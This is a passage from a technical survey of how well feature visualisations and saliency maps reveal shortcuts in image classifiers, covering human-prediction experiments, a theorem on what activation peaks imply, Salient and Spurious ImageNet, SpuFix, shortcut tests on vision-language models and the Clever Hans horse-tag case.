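All of these results might reflect the age of GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Larger networks have more neurons, so each neuron could specialise in a single thing, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task, choosing between two photographs, with nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet to networks with over ten times as many weights, and some had been trained on 400 million images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people and kept the 76,000 that passed all their quality checks.

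None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Generated images helped less than photographs for every network on which the researchers tried both. They made none for transformers, because they knew of no generally accepted method. Generated images from an adversarially robust ResNet-50 helped people considerably more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, which supports the view that robust networks give clearer pictures, but photographs helped more even for the robust network.

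The recipe may explain some of the poor results for newer networks. Researchers had developed it mostly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues could adjust only the most important settings for each of the other networks. People seemed to do worse on more accurate networks when they saw generated images, but accuracy made no difference when they saw photographs, which need no recipe. Görgün and colleagues later found that ResNet-50 gave the right label to only 21.3% of the class images they made for it with the Fourier recipe, and an image that a network mislabels is a poor guide to how it recognises the intended class.

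Using slightly less extreme test photographs lowered accuracy much more than any difference between networks did. In the original task, the two test photographs came from the very top and bottom of the channel's activation range. When the researchers used photographs from around the 99th percentile instead, in tests on two versions of ResNet-50, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as examples and close to chance with generated images. They also found that activations tail off smoothly towards the top, so the less extreme photographs probably activate the channel for the same reason as the most extreme ones. Most of the photographs a classifier meets in use are far less extreme than these, so even the original 82% is weak evidence of how well people could predict its ordinary behaviour.

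#### A flaw in the choice between two photographs

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a problem with comparing networks in this way. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about what a channel responds to. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a transformer. They could still see the weakly activating examples, so they could rule out a photograph that looked like those.

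The difference in starting levels is enough to reverse one of the 2023 comparisons. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own starting level and ViT-B/32 was about 26 above its own. Starting levels matter less for the comparison between generated images and photographs. In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues also showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, which makes ruling things out much harder. Photographs still did better, at 73% against 64% for generated images.

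Instead of asking people to choose, Colin and colleagues had them either click on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active or describe the feature in words. They tested learned features instead of single neurons. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 86. Four general-purpose networks of similar size, including CLIP and DINOv3, scored between 71 and 80. People felt most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which came last on the clicking task. The study confirms that newer networks haven't become easier to interpret, but it can't show how much the generated image contributed, because each participant saw it together with nine photographs and their heatmaps.

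### Comparing activations layer by layer

Experiments with people can't distinguish a bad picture from one that people misread. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves people out and compares how the network itself processes generated images and photographs. If an image generated for the class "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same neurons as photographs of cats do, in the middle of the network as well as at the end.

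They picked ten ImageNet classes at random, generated ten class images for each with the standard recipe, and ran them through GoogLeNet along with photographs. For each layer they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high when the same neurons are relatively active in both. The raw number is hard to interpret, because even two photographs of cats differ in many ways. They therefore put it on a scale between two reference points:

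$$s = \frac{r_{\text{class image}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{class image}}$ is the average correlation between class images and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average for two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ is the average for two photographs of different classes. For the class "cat", a score of 1 means that the class image resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph from another class, such as pizza, does. If the three correlations in some layer were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be 0.1.

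The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A low score is unsurprising in the earliest layers, since a drawing of a cat can have quite different edges and colours from a photograph of one. But some of the low scores came from layers whose neurons, according to Olah and colleagues, respond to parts of objects.

The arm a person sees in a class image may not be what raises the score, which would mislead someone looking for shortcuts. A real arm might activate the dumbbell neuron through channels for skin and elbows, while the generated picture activates it through channels that respond to a fine pattern nobody notices. The higher similarity in the late layers doesn't rule this out, because similar activations there can arise by different routes, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

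They also considered whether any unfamiliar image would fail the check. They computed new reference points from two other collections of photographs, one with no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection still produced far more similar activations in GoogLeNet than a generated class image and an ImageNet photograph did. Unfamiliar subject matter therefore doesn't explain the result, although a generated image may differ more from the network's training images than any photograph does.

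Some of the low similarity may come from differences in layout. The comparison treats each position in a channel separately, and class images often scatter several partial copies of an object across the frame, while a photograph usually has one near the middle. Two images could therefore contain the same features in different places and still get a low score. A comparison that ignored position would help show how much layout matters. Tests on other networks would also be useful, since the published result covers only one network and one recipe.

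Passing the check wouldn't prove that a picture shows what a neuron responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass easily but hide the fact that the cow is irrelevant. Photographs that strongly activate the neuron pass automatically, for much the same reason. VITAL should also do well, because it matches the activations of photographs, including any activations that the grass produced.

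Geirhos and colleagues also show that a model's owner can alter its visualisations without noticeably altering its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

### What a peak reveals about everything else

*Don't trust your eyes* ends by examining what any method of this kind can guarantee. Activation maximisation looks for the point where a function peaks, but that point reveals little about the function's values elsewhere. For example, let $x$ be how much of an arm is visible, from 0 to 1. Neurons with activations $x^{10}$ and $1-(1-x)^{10}$ both rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, but when half the arm is visible, the first gives about 0.001 and the second about 0.999.

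The theorem makes this general. Suppose a person knows which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Let $D$ be any rule for turning this knowledge into a prediction for every other image. Then for any neuron $f$ there is another, $f'$, with exactly the same two images and the same two activations, for which

$$\max_x\,|f'(x) - D(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

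Someone who ignored the generated images and always predicted the midpoint between the minimum and maximum activations would never be off by more than half the distance between them. Using the images can't guarantee a smaller error than that, or even a correct answer about whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The result changes only if one knows a good deal about the function beforehand:

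| What is known about the function | Can the two images guarantee a close prediction? | Can they guarantee which extreme is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (its graph never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
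| It is a weighted sum of several inputs | Not in general | Not in general |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Even for a function as simple as a weighted sum, the image that maximises a neuron's output may not show how the neuron responds to other images. For example, suppose two neurons compute $0.9d + 0.1a$ and $0.1d + 0.9a$, where $d$ and $a$ are the strengths of a dumbbell and an arm and neither can go above 1. Both outputs peak at 1 when the dumbbell and the arm are at full strength, so the two neurons have the same maximising image. But an arm alone gives 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. A penalty on the image's magnitude solves this case, because each object then appears at a strength proportional to its weight. Geirhos and colleagues mention regularisation as a possible solution for weighted sums, but a deep network is not a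 weighted sum of its pixels, so the solution may not carry over.

A limit on how fast the function can change helps in a different way, by narrowing the range of possible activations. In the half-hidden arm example, a maximum rate of change of 1.2 would rule out both neurons and require the activation at $x = 0.5$ to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Adversarially robust networks tend to change more slowly with their input than ordinary ones, which fits the finding that people learned more from the robust ResNet-50's generated images.

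Some preliminary evidence also suggests that simpler neurons are easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues measured the simplicity of 84 GoogLeNet units by how much the direction of the gradient changed over the first steps of optimisation. People had been better at interpreting units where it changed less (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was not related to how well people did.

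### Whether a guarantee is the right standard

The theorem is consistent with the experiments in which people did better than chance. It implies that for every neuron someone predicts well, there is another with the same visualisation that they would predict badly, but training may rarely produce the second kind. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network could easily learn their counterexamples, which are simple functions, but they leave open how often this happens. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer photographs, because two neurons can share their five or ten most activating photographs and differ on everything else.

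Researchers don't need a guarantee that generated images are accurate if they only use them to suggest hypotheses. If a class image for "dumbbell" contains an arm and the network turns out not to rely on arms, the researcher has only lost the time it takes to test some photographs of arms. The images' usefulness for this purpose depends on how many of the suggestions are correct and how many real shortcuts never appear in a picture, which neither the theorem nor the prediction experiments measure. A guarantee does matter when someone wants to use an image as proof, especially proof that the network ignores something. A dumbbell image with no arm doesn't show that the network ignores arms, and the theorem explains why a clearer picture of the same peak wouldn't either. Bladon and Bent similarly warn that a very high predicted response to the image they generated for a face area of the brain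 doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

Even under a weaker standard, generated images have to be compared with the easier option of looking at photographs. The experiments suggest looking at photographs first. Zhou and colleagues argue for also generating images, because searching a large collection for every neuron takes a lot of computation, the collection may not contain the most informative image, and it is often hard to tell which part of a photograph matters. The 2021 experiment doesn't refute the last point, since photographs didn't help people much in identifying the part that mattered either.

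Some recent work already uses generated images as supporting evidence. In *SpiderNets* (2025), Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues trained networks to predict how frightening people find pictures of spiders. To check that the networks used the spiders, they compared Grad-CAM maps with hand-drawn outlines in 281 images. They also generated 500 images to maximise the fear predicted by a ResNet-50, and published nine of those with the highest activations. With the same settings, a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, gave shimmering patterns that people could hardly interpret. The other 491 ResNet-50 images might be more useful than the nine for finding unexpected cues, because a web or a human hand that appears in only some of them would still be worth testing.

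Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also recommend always combining it with other methods, including examining photographs from the dataset.

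## Testing whether the suspected shortcut triggers the class

Once a saliency map or a generated image has suggested that a network uses arms to recognise dumbbells, the obvious next step is to run the network on photographs of arms without dumbbells. The result means little without something to compare it with, so a full test needs four sets of photographs. Suppose a network labels the following shares of them "dumbbell" (the numbers are invented):

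| | Arm | No arm |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell | 90% | 60% |
| No dumbbell | 20% | 1% |

### What the four rates mean

When a photograph contains a dumbbell, the network labels it "dumbbell" 90% of the time if an arm is present and 60% if not, so the arm helps the network to recognise dumbbells. When there is no dumbbell, an arm raises the rate from 1% to 20%, which makes it a harmful shortcut. The network isn't just labelling a fifth of all photographs "dumbbell", because the rate is only 1% when both the dumbbell and the arm are absent. The network has also learned something about the object itself, since a dumbbell with no arm raises the rate from 1% to 60%.

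A researcher who measured only one row of the table could miss a shortcut. If either object is enough for the full score, removing the arm from a photograph of a weightlifter does not change the score. If both are required, an arm alone scores nothing.

The arm raises the rate by 30 points with a dumbbell and by 19 without one, but it multiplies the odds of the label by 6 with a dumbbell (from 1.5 to 9) and by about 25 without one. The gaps in points therefore don't show that the arm matters more when there is a dumbbell. They are also hard to compare because a rate can't exceed 100%, so it has less room to rise when it is already high. Anyone publishing such a test should give all four rates, not just the differences.

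The photographs also have to be comparable. If most of the arms belong to athletes in gyms while the photographs with neither object show kitchens, the 19 points could come from the gym. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found that an object's size and position can also affect how much a network relies on the background. The objects in *Hard ImageNet*, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with very strong shortcuts, are smaller and further from the centre than those in an easier dataset. A dumbbell on the floor should therefore take up about as much of the frame as one in a hand. The measured rate will also vary by chance. If the true rate is 20%, a random sample of 75 photographs of arms would usually give a rate between 11% and 29%.

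Several of the studies below include the class "dumbbell", but none reports all four rates for arms.

### Salient ImageNet: adding noise to the cue

To find cues to test, Singla and Feizi searched 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and built Salient ImageNet, a version of the dataset that marks core and spurious features. They used an adversarially robust ResNet-50 because the neurons of such networks give pictures that people can interpret. For each class, they took the training photographs that the network assigned to it and averaged the activation of every neuron in the next-to-last layer. They multiplied each neuron's average by its weight for the class to get its average contribution to the class score, then kept the five neurons that contributed most.

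For each neuron, five crowd workers then judged whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five photographs of the class that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the photographs that a program had altered to activate it more strongly. If most of the workers chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious. An early version of the question asked whether one could remove the feature without changing the object's name. Workers given that version called a dog's limbs spurious, because people would still call the animal a dog if its limbs weren't visible.

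When a heatmap covers several objects, the amplified copies can show which one the neuron responds to. One heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the amplified copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. But workers were instructed to use the copies only in such cases, and their written reasons mention the highlighted areas more than 1,200 times and the amplified ones only 29 times. The labels therefore depend mostly on heatmaps and only slightly on feature visualisation.

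The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class–feature pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, in 357 classes.

To measure how much a network relies on a feature, Singla and Feizi added noise to the part of the photograph where the feature appears:

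$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m).$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and the mask $m$ is close to 1 where the neuron is active and close to 0 elsewhere. They preferred noise to a black patch because it leaves the content visible and keeps the image more like the training photographs.

The clearest example is "drake", a male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised about 95% of the drakes. Noise on spurious features such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core features such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6. This exaggerates the difference, because the masks for spurious features let through more noise in total. When the researchers strengthened the noise on core features to make the totals similar, the largest drop from that noise rose to 16.9 points. The network still depended more on the surroundings than on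 the duck, but the ratio between the drops fell from about nine to between two and three.

Every photograph in this test contains a duck, so the test can't show whether water alone would produce the label "drake". The network may also treat the noisy water as evidence for another class, which would account for part of the drop.

### Sorting real photographs by how much of the cue they contain

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) ranked the photographs of each class by the activations of its spurious neurons, after putting the neurons on a common scale. They then compared a network's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. For "otter", the top-ranked photographs show otters in water and the bottom-ranked ones show otters on land. The accuracy comparison estimates the "dumbbell" row of the table above from photographs with no added noise or other alterations.

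All 89 networks tested did worse on photographs with little of the cue. The classes with the largest gaps were also similar across networks, and the paper concludes from this that the training data matters far more than the method of training. Photographs without the usual surroundings may be harder in other ways too, so the gap can overstate reliance on the cue. The gap can also be negative. In some classes accuracy was lower when the cue was present, because the cue is more strongly linked to another class. Many of the photographs that caused these negative gaps had wrong labels or contained several objects.

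### Spurious ImageNet: the cue without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues were looking specifically for harmful shortcuts, so they needed evidence about the bottom row. Their search also starts from each neuron's contribution to the class score, $\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$, which multiplies each activation by its weight for class $k$. But they looked at how these contributions vary between photographs of the class, not at their average.

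The tool for this is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of lists varies most. If some photographs of hummingbirds contain a feeder and others don't, the neurons that respond to feeders will rise and fall together, and one of the directions may capture them. Let $v_l$ be the $l$-th direction, scaled to length 1, $s_l$ the sum of the numbers in it, and $\bar\psi_k$ the average list for the class. The component's contribution to the class score is

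$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l\; v_l^\top\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big),$$

and the score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant $c_k$, which is the same for every photograph:

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x).$$

For example, take two neurons and the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If a photograph's contributions exceed the class average by 2 and 1, the components contribute 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. These add up to 3, the same total as the neurons' 2 + 1.

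For each component, a program then started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a fixed limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible, without aiming for a high class probability. The network was robust, as in Salient ImageNet. If the resulting picture shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still gives "hummingbird" a high probability, a feeder alone is probably enough. This is a cleverer use of feature visualisation than the dumbbell pictures of 2015, which showed the object and the suspected cue together.

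The researchers generated pictures for the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten whose pictures got the highest class probability. A person then checked whether the picture mainly showed something other than the object, whether the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l$ all contained it, and whether Grad-CAM maps mostly avoided the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 shortcuts in 233 classes.

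To test the cues in real photographs rather than generated pictures, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a separate collection, by $\alpha_l$ and looked for ones with the cue but not the object. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. For each photograph, two people had to agree that the object was missing, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict its class anyway. Classifiers labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They labelled some feeders "hummingbird" even when there were bees on them, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

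These photographs show that harmful shortcuts exist in ordinary classifiers, but they were chosen because they misled two of the four classifiers, so they can't be used to estimate how often a feeder misleads one. A small extra test gives a better idea of the frequency. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings by canals and US flags, without using any network to choose them. Their robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole".

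### Results by training set

The dataset's main measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a random test photograph of the class gets a higher class probability than a random photograph of the cue alone. A network that ignores the cue should score close to 1, and 0.5 is chance. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.279 for "flagpole", so a photograph of a flag without a pole usually got a higher "flagpole" probability than a photograph of a flagpole.

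The table gives the AUCs that Neuhaus and colleagues measured in 2023, averaged over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The ranges exclude the robust networks.

| Training data | Range across networks | ConvNeXt-L | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.748–0.882 | 0.803 | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-21k, then the 1,000 classes | 0.845–0.921 | 0.910 | 0.917 |
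| ImageNet-21k only | 0.808–0.951 | 0.943 | 0.931 |
| JFT-300M | 0.875–0.924 | – | – |
| LAION-2B (captioned images) | 0.858–0.912 | 0.858–0.879 | – |

The larger ImageNet probably helps because "flag", "bird feeder" and "eucalyptus" are classes in it, so a network has to tell them apart from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. Returning to the 1,000 classes afterwards undoes some of the gain.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still rely on a serious shortcut, because AUC depends only on which photographs score higher. For "quill", whose shortcut is handwriting, a ConvNeXt-L trained on both versions of ImageNet had an AUC of 0.93, yet it labelled most of the photographs of handwriting "quill". Neuhaus and colleagues give the share as 71% in one place and 76% in another, but the predictions they list come to 62 out of 75, or 83%. The problem is worse for "puck". The puck is often too small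 to see or outside the frame, and all 75 photographs of ice hockey players with no puck got the label.

The two robust networks had by far the lowest averages, 0.630 and 0.651. Singla and colleagues also found, with the noise test, that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features, but Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had the smallest accuracy gaps. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an accuracy gap is measured only on photographs that contain the object, whereas the AUC also uses photographs that don't. Low overall accuracy may also affect both measures, since it leaves less room for a gap and lowers the probabilities for real photographs of the class. The photographs in Spurious ImageNet came from a search with one of the robust networks, which makes that network look worse. It is too early to say whether adversarial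 training generally makes networks rely on shortcuts more or less.

### SpuFix: subtracting the shortcut

Because the class score is a sum of components, it is possible to remove a shortcut's contribution without retraining. SpuFix, also from Neuhaus and colleagues, subtracts the contribution of each component in $\mathcal{S}_k$, the set of shortcuts found for class $k$, whenever it is positive:

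$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a feeder with no hummingbird has a hummingbird score of 9, of which the feeder component contributes 4, and the next-best class scores 6. SpuFix subtracts the 4, which lowers the hummingbird score to 5, so the classifier picks the other class. If a hummingbird at the feeder raises the original score to 14, the corrected score is 10 and the label is still hummingbird.

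On the robust ResNet-50, the average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and the AUC for "flagpole" rose from 0.279 to 0.819. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the correct answers the model lost had depended on the shortcut, because in classes such as "puck" the object is often not visible in the cropped test image.

To use SpuFix on another network, the researchers look for the direction in that network's own contributions that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training photographs of the class. The benefit is much smaller than on the original network. ConvNeXt-L rose from 0.803 to 0.819 and the transformer VOLO-D5 from 0.882 to 0.907, and neither lost accuracy.

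This test is somewhat circular because the method subtracts the same quantity that the researchers used to find the test photographs. The thirty photographs collected without a network are therefore a useful check. On these, SpuFix reduced the wrong "hummingbird" labels from six to three, "gondola" from eight to four and "flagpole" from seven to none. The new labels were often no better. For example, three of the feeders became "red wine", "lipstick" and "vase". ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include feeders, so the network can't label the feeder photographs correctly, but SpuFix can stop it from labelling them "hummingbird".

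### Why the two searches find different shortcuts

| | Salient ImageNet | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per class | Five neurons with the largest average contribution | Ten components, from the 128 that vary most |
| Generated picture starts from | A training photograph | Plain grey |
| Who decides | A majority of five crowd workers | Two people, who must agree |
| What counts | Any feature outside the object | A feature that seems enough to trigger the class |
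| Shortcuts found | 630 in 357 classes | 322 in 233 classes |
| Test | Noise on the cue, with the object present | Photographs of the cue without the object |

As expected, the stricter definition gives fewer shortcuts, but the 322 are not simply the worst of the 630. Neuhaus and colleagues report that Salient ImageNet lists no shortcut for 46 of the 100 classes in their dataset, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "dumbbell".

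Averaging may explain many of these omissions. Suppose a neuron for feathers contributes 1 to the score of every hummingbird photograph, and a neuron for feeders contributes 4 in the 15% that show one. The feeder neuron's average is only 0.6, so it ranks below the feather neuron, even though it contributes four times as much when a feeder is present. Several of the top neurons can also respond to nearly the same thing. For "groom", four of the five responded to very similar photographs, and the workers labelled three of those neurons spurious and one core. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their own search to the robust network behind Salient ImageNet, they found the feeder, which none of its top five neurons had represented.

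For "dumbbell", one search found no shortcut and the other found one strong enough to include in its dataset. Pictures of athletes that classifiers wrongly label "dumbbell" come closest to testing Google's suspicion, but they can't show whether the arms or something else in them triggers the label.

### Vision-language models

Many people now classify images by asking a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture in words. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) applied the four-set test to five of these models. For each object, GPT-4 proposed 32 things that often appear with it, and filters removed any that were part of the object or hard to detect. An object detector then scored every photograph for each remaining cue. The researchers took the photographs with the highest and lowest scores, asked the model in three wordings whether the object was there, and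 kept the cue with the largest gap between the two groups.

The table shows each model's percentage of yes answers, averaged over the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. The photographs came from ImageNet.

| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
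| LLaVA-1.6 | 93.0 | 77.3 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 83.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

A cue made false reports of the object 10 to 26 times as common. For LLaVA, a feeder was again the cue that most often led to a false report of a bird. All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models.

The rows look like the invented table for dumbbells, but the two halves of a row may refer to different cues, because the pipeline selects the cue separately for photographs with the object and photographs without it. Picking the largest of many gaps also inflates the result. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the effect is real. This comparison is convincing for the averages but is weaker evidence for any single class.

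For the class "dumbbell", for example, the cues with the largest recognition gaps were a kettlebell for Qwen2-VL (6 points), a yoga block for Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini (6 points), floor tiles for LLaVA (8 points) and a fitness tracker for Llama-3.2 (12.7 points). With 50 photographs at each end of the ranking, a gap of 6 points is a difference of three photographs, and the largest of a couple of dozen gaps could easily reach that by chance. Arms are not among these top cues, which is weak evidence against a strong effect of arms in these models but doesn't bear on the 2015 network.

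When Hosseini and colleagues told three of the models to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds, false reports when a cue was present rose from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Naming the strongest cue in the prompt reduced false reports somewhat, but the gap remained. Part of the cause is in the image-processing half of the model. Simple classifiers trained only on image features, without a language model, had an average recognition gap of about 6 points, much the same as the full Qwen2-VL.

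### Automated searches from 2026

In SpurLens, a language model has to suggest the cue. *SPELUNKA* (2026) takes its candidates from the photographs instead. One model captions each image, another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings mentioned in the caption, and a program merges synonyms such as "tv" and "television". The method then looks for links between these candidates and the tested model's answers about a chosen object. This can reveal an unexpected cue, such as a brick wall, but it can't find anything the captions omit, and a caption for a photograph of a weightlifter may well not mention an arm.

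*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches inside a vision transformer for spurious concepts, which it defines as those that have a high weight for a class but rarely appear with it in a broad mixture of datasets. The examples are again "freight car" and "hummingbird". A concept that has a high weight and often appears with the class counts as causal. Arms would therefore count as causal for dumbbells if most photographs of dumbbells showed them, so the method could miss the shortcut that Google suspected.

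Other searches generate their test images. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use an image generator whose internal settings each control roughly one property. Their program changes one setting at a time and records the change in the class score. If the score changes by more than a threshold, a vision-language model classifies the change to the image as relevant or irrelevant to the task. In a test of a classifier that detects glasses, changing only the eyebrows or the sunlight was sometimes enough to change the prediction. Comparing nearly identical images is better than comparing two sets of unrelated photographs, as long as the generator changes only one thing. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't always, and that altering the glasses can slightly alter the eyebrows. They also count a feature as spurious if it meets their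 definition in a single pair of images, so a list of such features doesn't show how often each one affects the prediction.

*UNBOX* (2026) looks for images and words that produce a high score for a class. For "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment, the network often responded to the straight edge of an unrelated object. For "baseball player", scenery typical of outdoor sports outweighed anything specific to baseball. Like the dumbbell pictures, these results only suggest shortcuts, and they need the same test on photographs.

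The four sets have also been used for training. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds cues with the SpurLens procedure and sorts photographs by whether they contain the object and the cue. It trains the model to keep its answers on photographs with only the object and to unlearn them on photographs with only the cue. A model could do both by answering no whenever it detects the cue, but it would then miss weightlifters' dumbbells. Testing on photographs with both is therefore essential, and the method reserves these and the photographs with neither for evaluation.

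These searches all describe cues in words or pictures, but some cues cannot be described in either. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in an image. Compression settings differ slightly between classes, and the link between setting and class is stronger in ImageNet-21k than in the 1,000-class version (0.067 against 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also more easily misled by these traces, although the same training reduces reliance on feeders and flags. To test whether the link causes this reliance, the researchers re-saved the 1,000-class photographs with 22 compression settings and varied how closely the settings were linked to the classes. Networks trained with a stronger link relied more on compression, and when the link was strong they recognised ordinary photographs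 less well.

This affects the four-set test too. If the photographs of arms come from a sports website and the others from a photo-sharing site, they may differ in compression as well as in content, and nobody sorting them by eye would notice. Re-saving all four sets with the same compression settings would reduce the difference, though traces of the earlier compression might survive.

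## Whether people find shortcuts they were not told about

The four-set test works only for a cue that someone already suspects. A saliency map or a generated image can raise that suspicion, but only if the person looking at it notices something odd. Several well-known cases suggest that people do notice. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers came across the cue and what they already suspected.

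### A photographer's tag in pictures of horses

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 object classes. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that compares small patches of a photograph with a learned vocabulary of typical patches and computes a weighted sum from the results. The two did about equally well on horses, scoring 81.6% and 80.5% in average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks photographs.

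The researchers were measuring how much each classifier relied on an object's surroundings, so they had reason to look outside the object, but they weren't looking for a copyright tag. Relevance propagation maps for the neural network highlighted the horse. For the Fisher vector classifier, almost all the relevance in one photograph fell in the bottom left corner, where a close look revealed the tag. An average of the maps for many horse photographs was bright in the same corner, so the pattern wasn't limited to that photograph.

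*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. Cutting the tag out greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". These tests are better evidence than the maps, because Clark and colleagues found in 2026 that relevance maps mark a watermark whether or not the network relies on it.

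### Sorting the maps into groups

Nobody can read thousands of maps carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. It makes a relevance map for every photograph of a class.
2. It shrinks each map to 20 by 20 squares.
3. It links each map to the few maps most similar to it, and records the links in a table $W$, where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if not.
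4. It computes the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal table of how many links each map has.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose two maps mark a tag, two mark a horse, and each is linked only to the other map that marks the same thing. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10, and the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for such jumps using a rescaled version of $L$.

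SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in upright photographs and tags in wide ones. The researchers already knew about the tag from reading maps by eye, but SpRAy also revealed a new shortcut, which the neural network used to classify aeroplanes.

The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by copying its edge pixels outwards. Aeroplane photographs often have plain sky at the top and bottom, which the padding extended into blue bands. The network had learned to treat these bands as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this. To confirm that the network used the bands, they tried other kinds of padding. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while plain sky blue lowered it much less. In photographs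 without aeroplanes, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the score.

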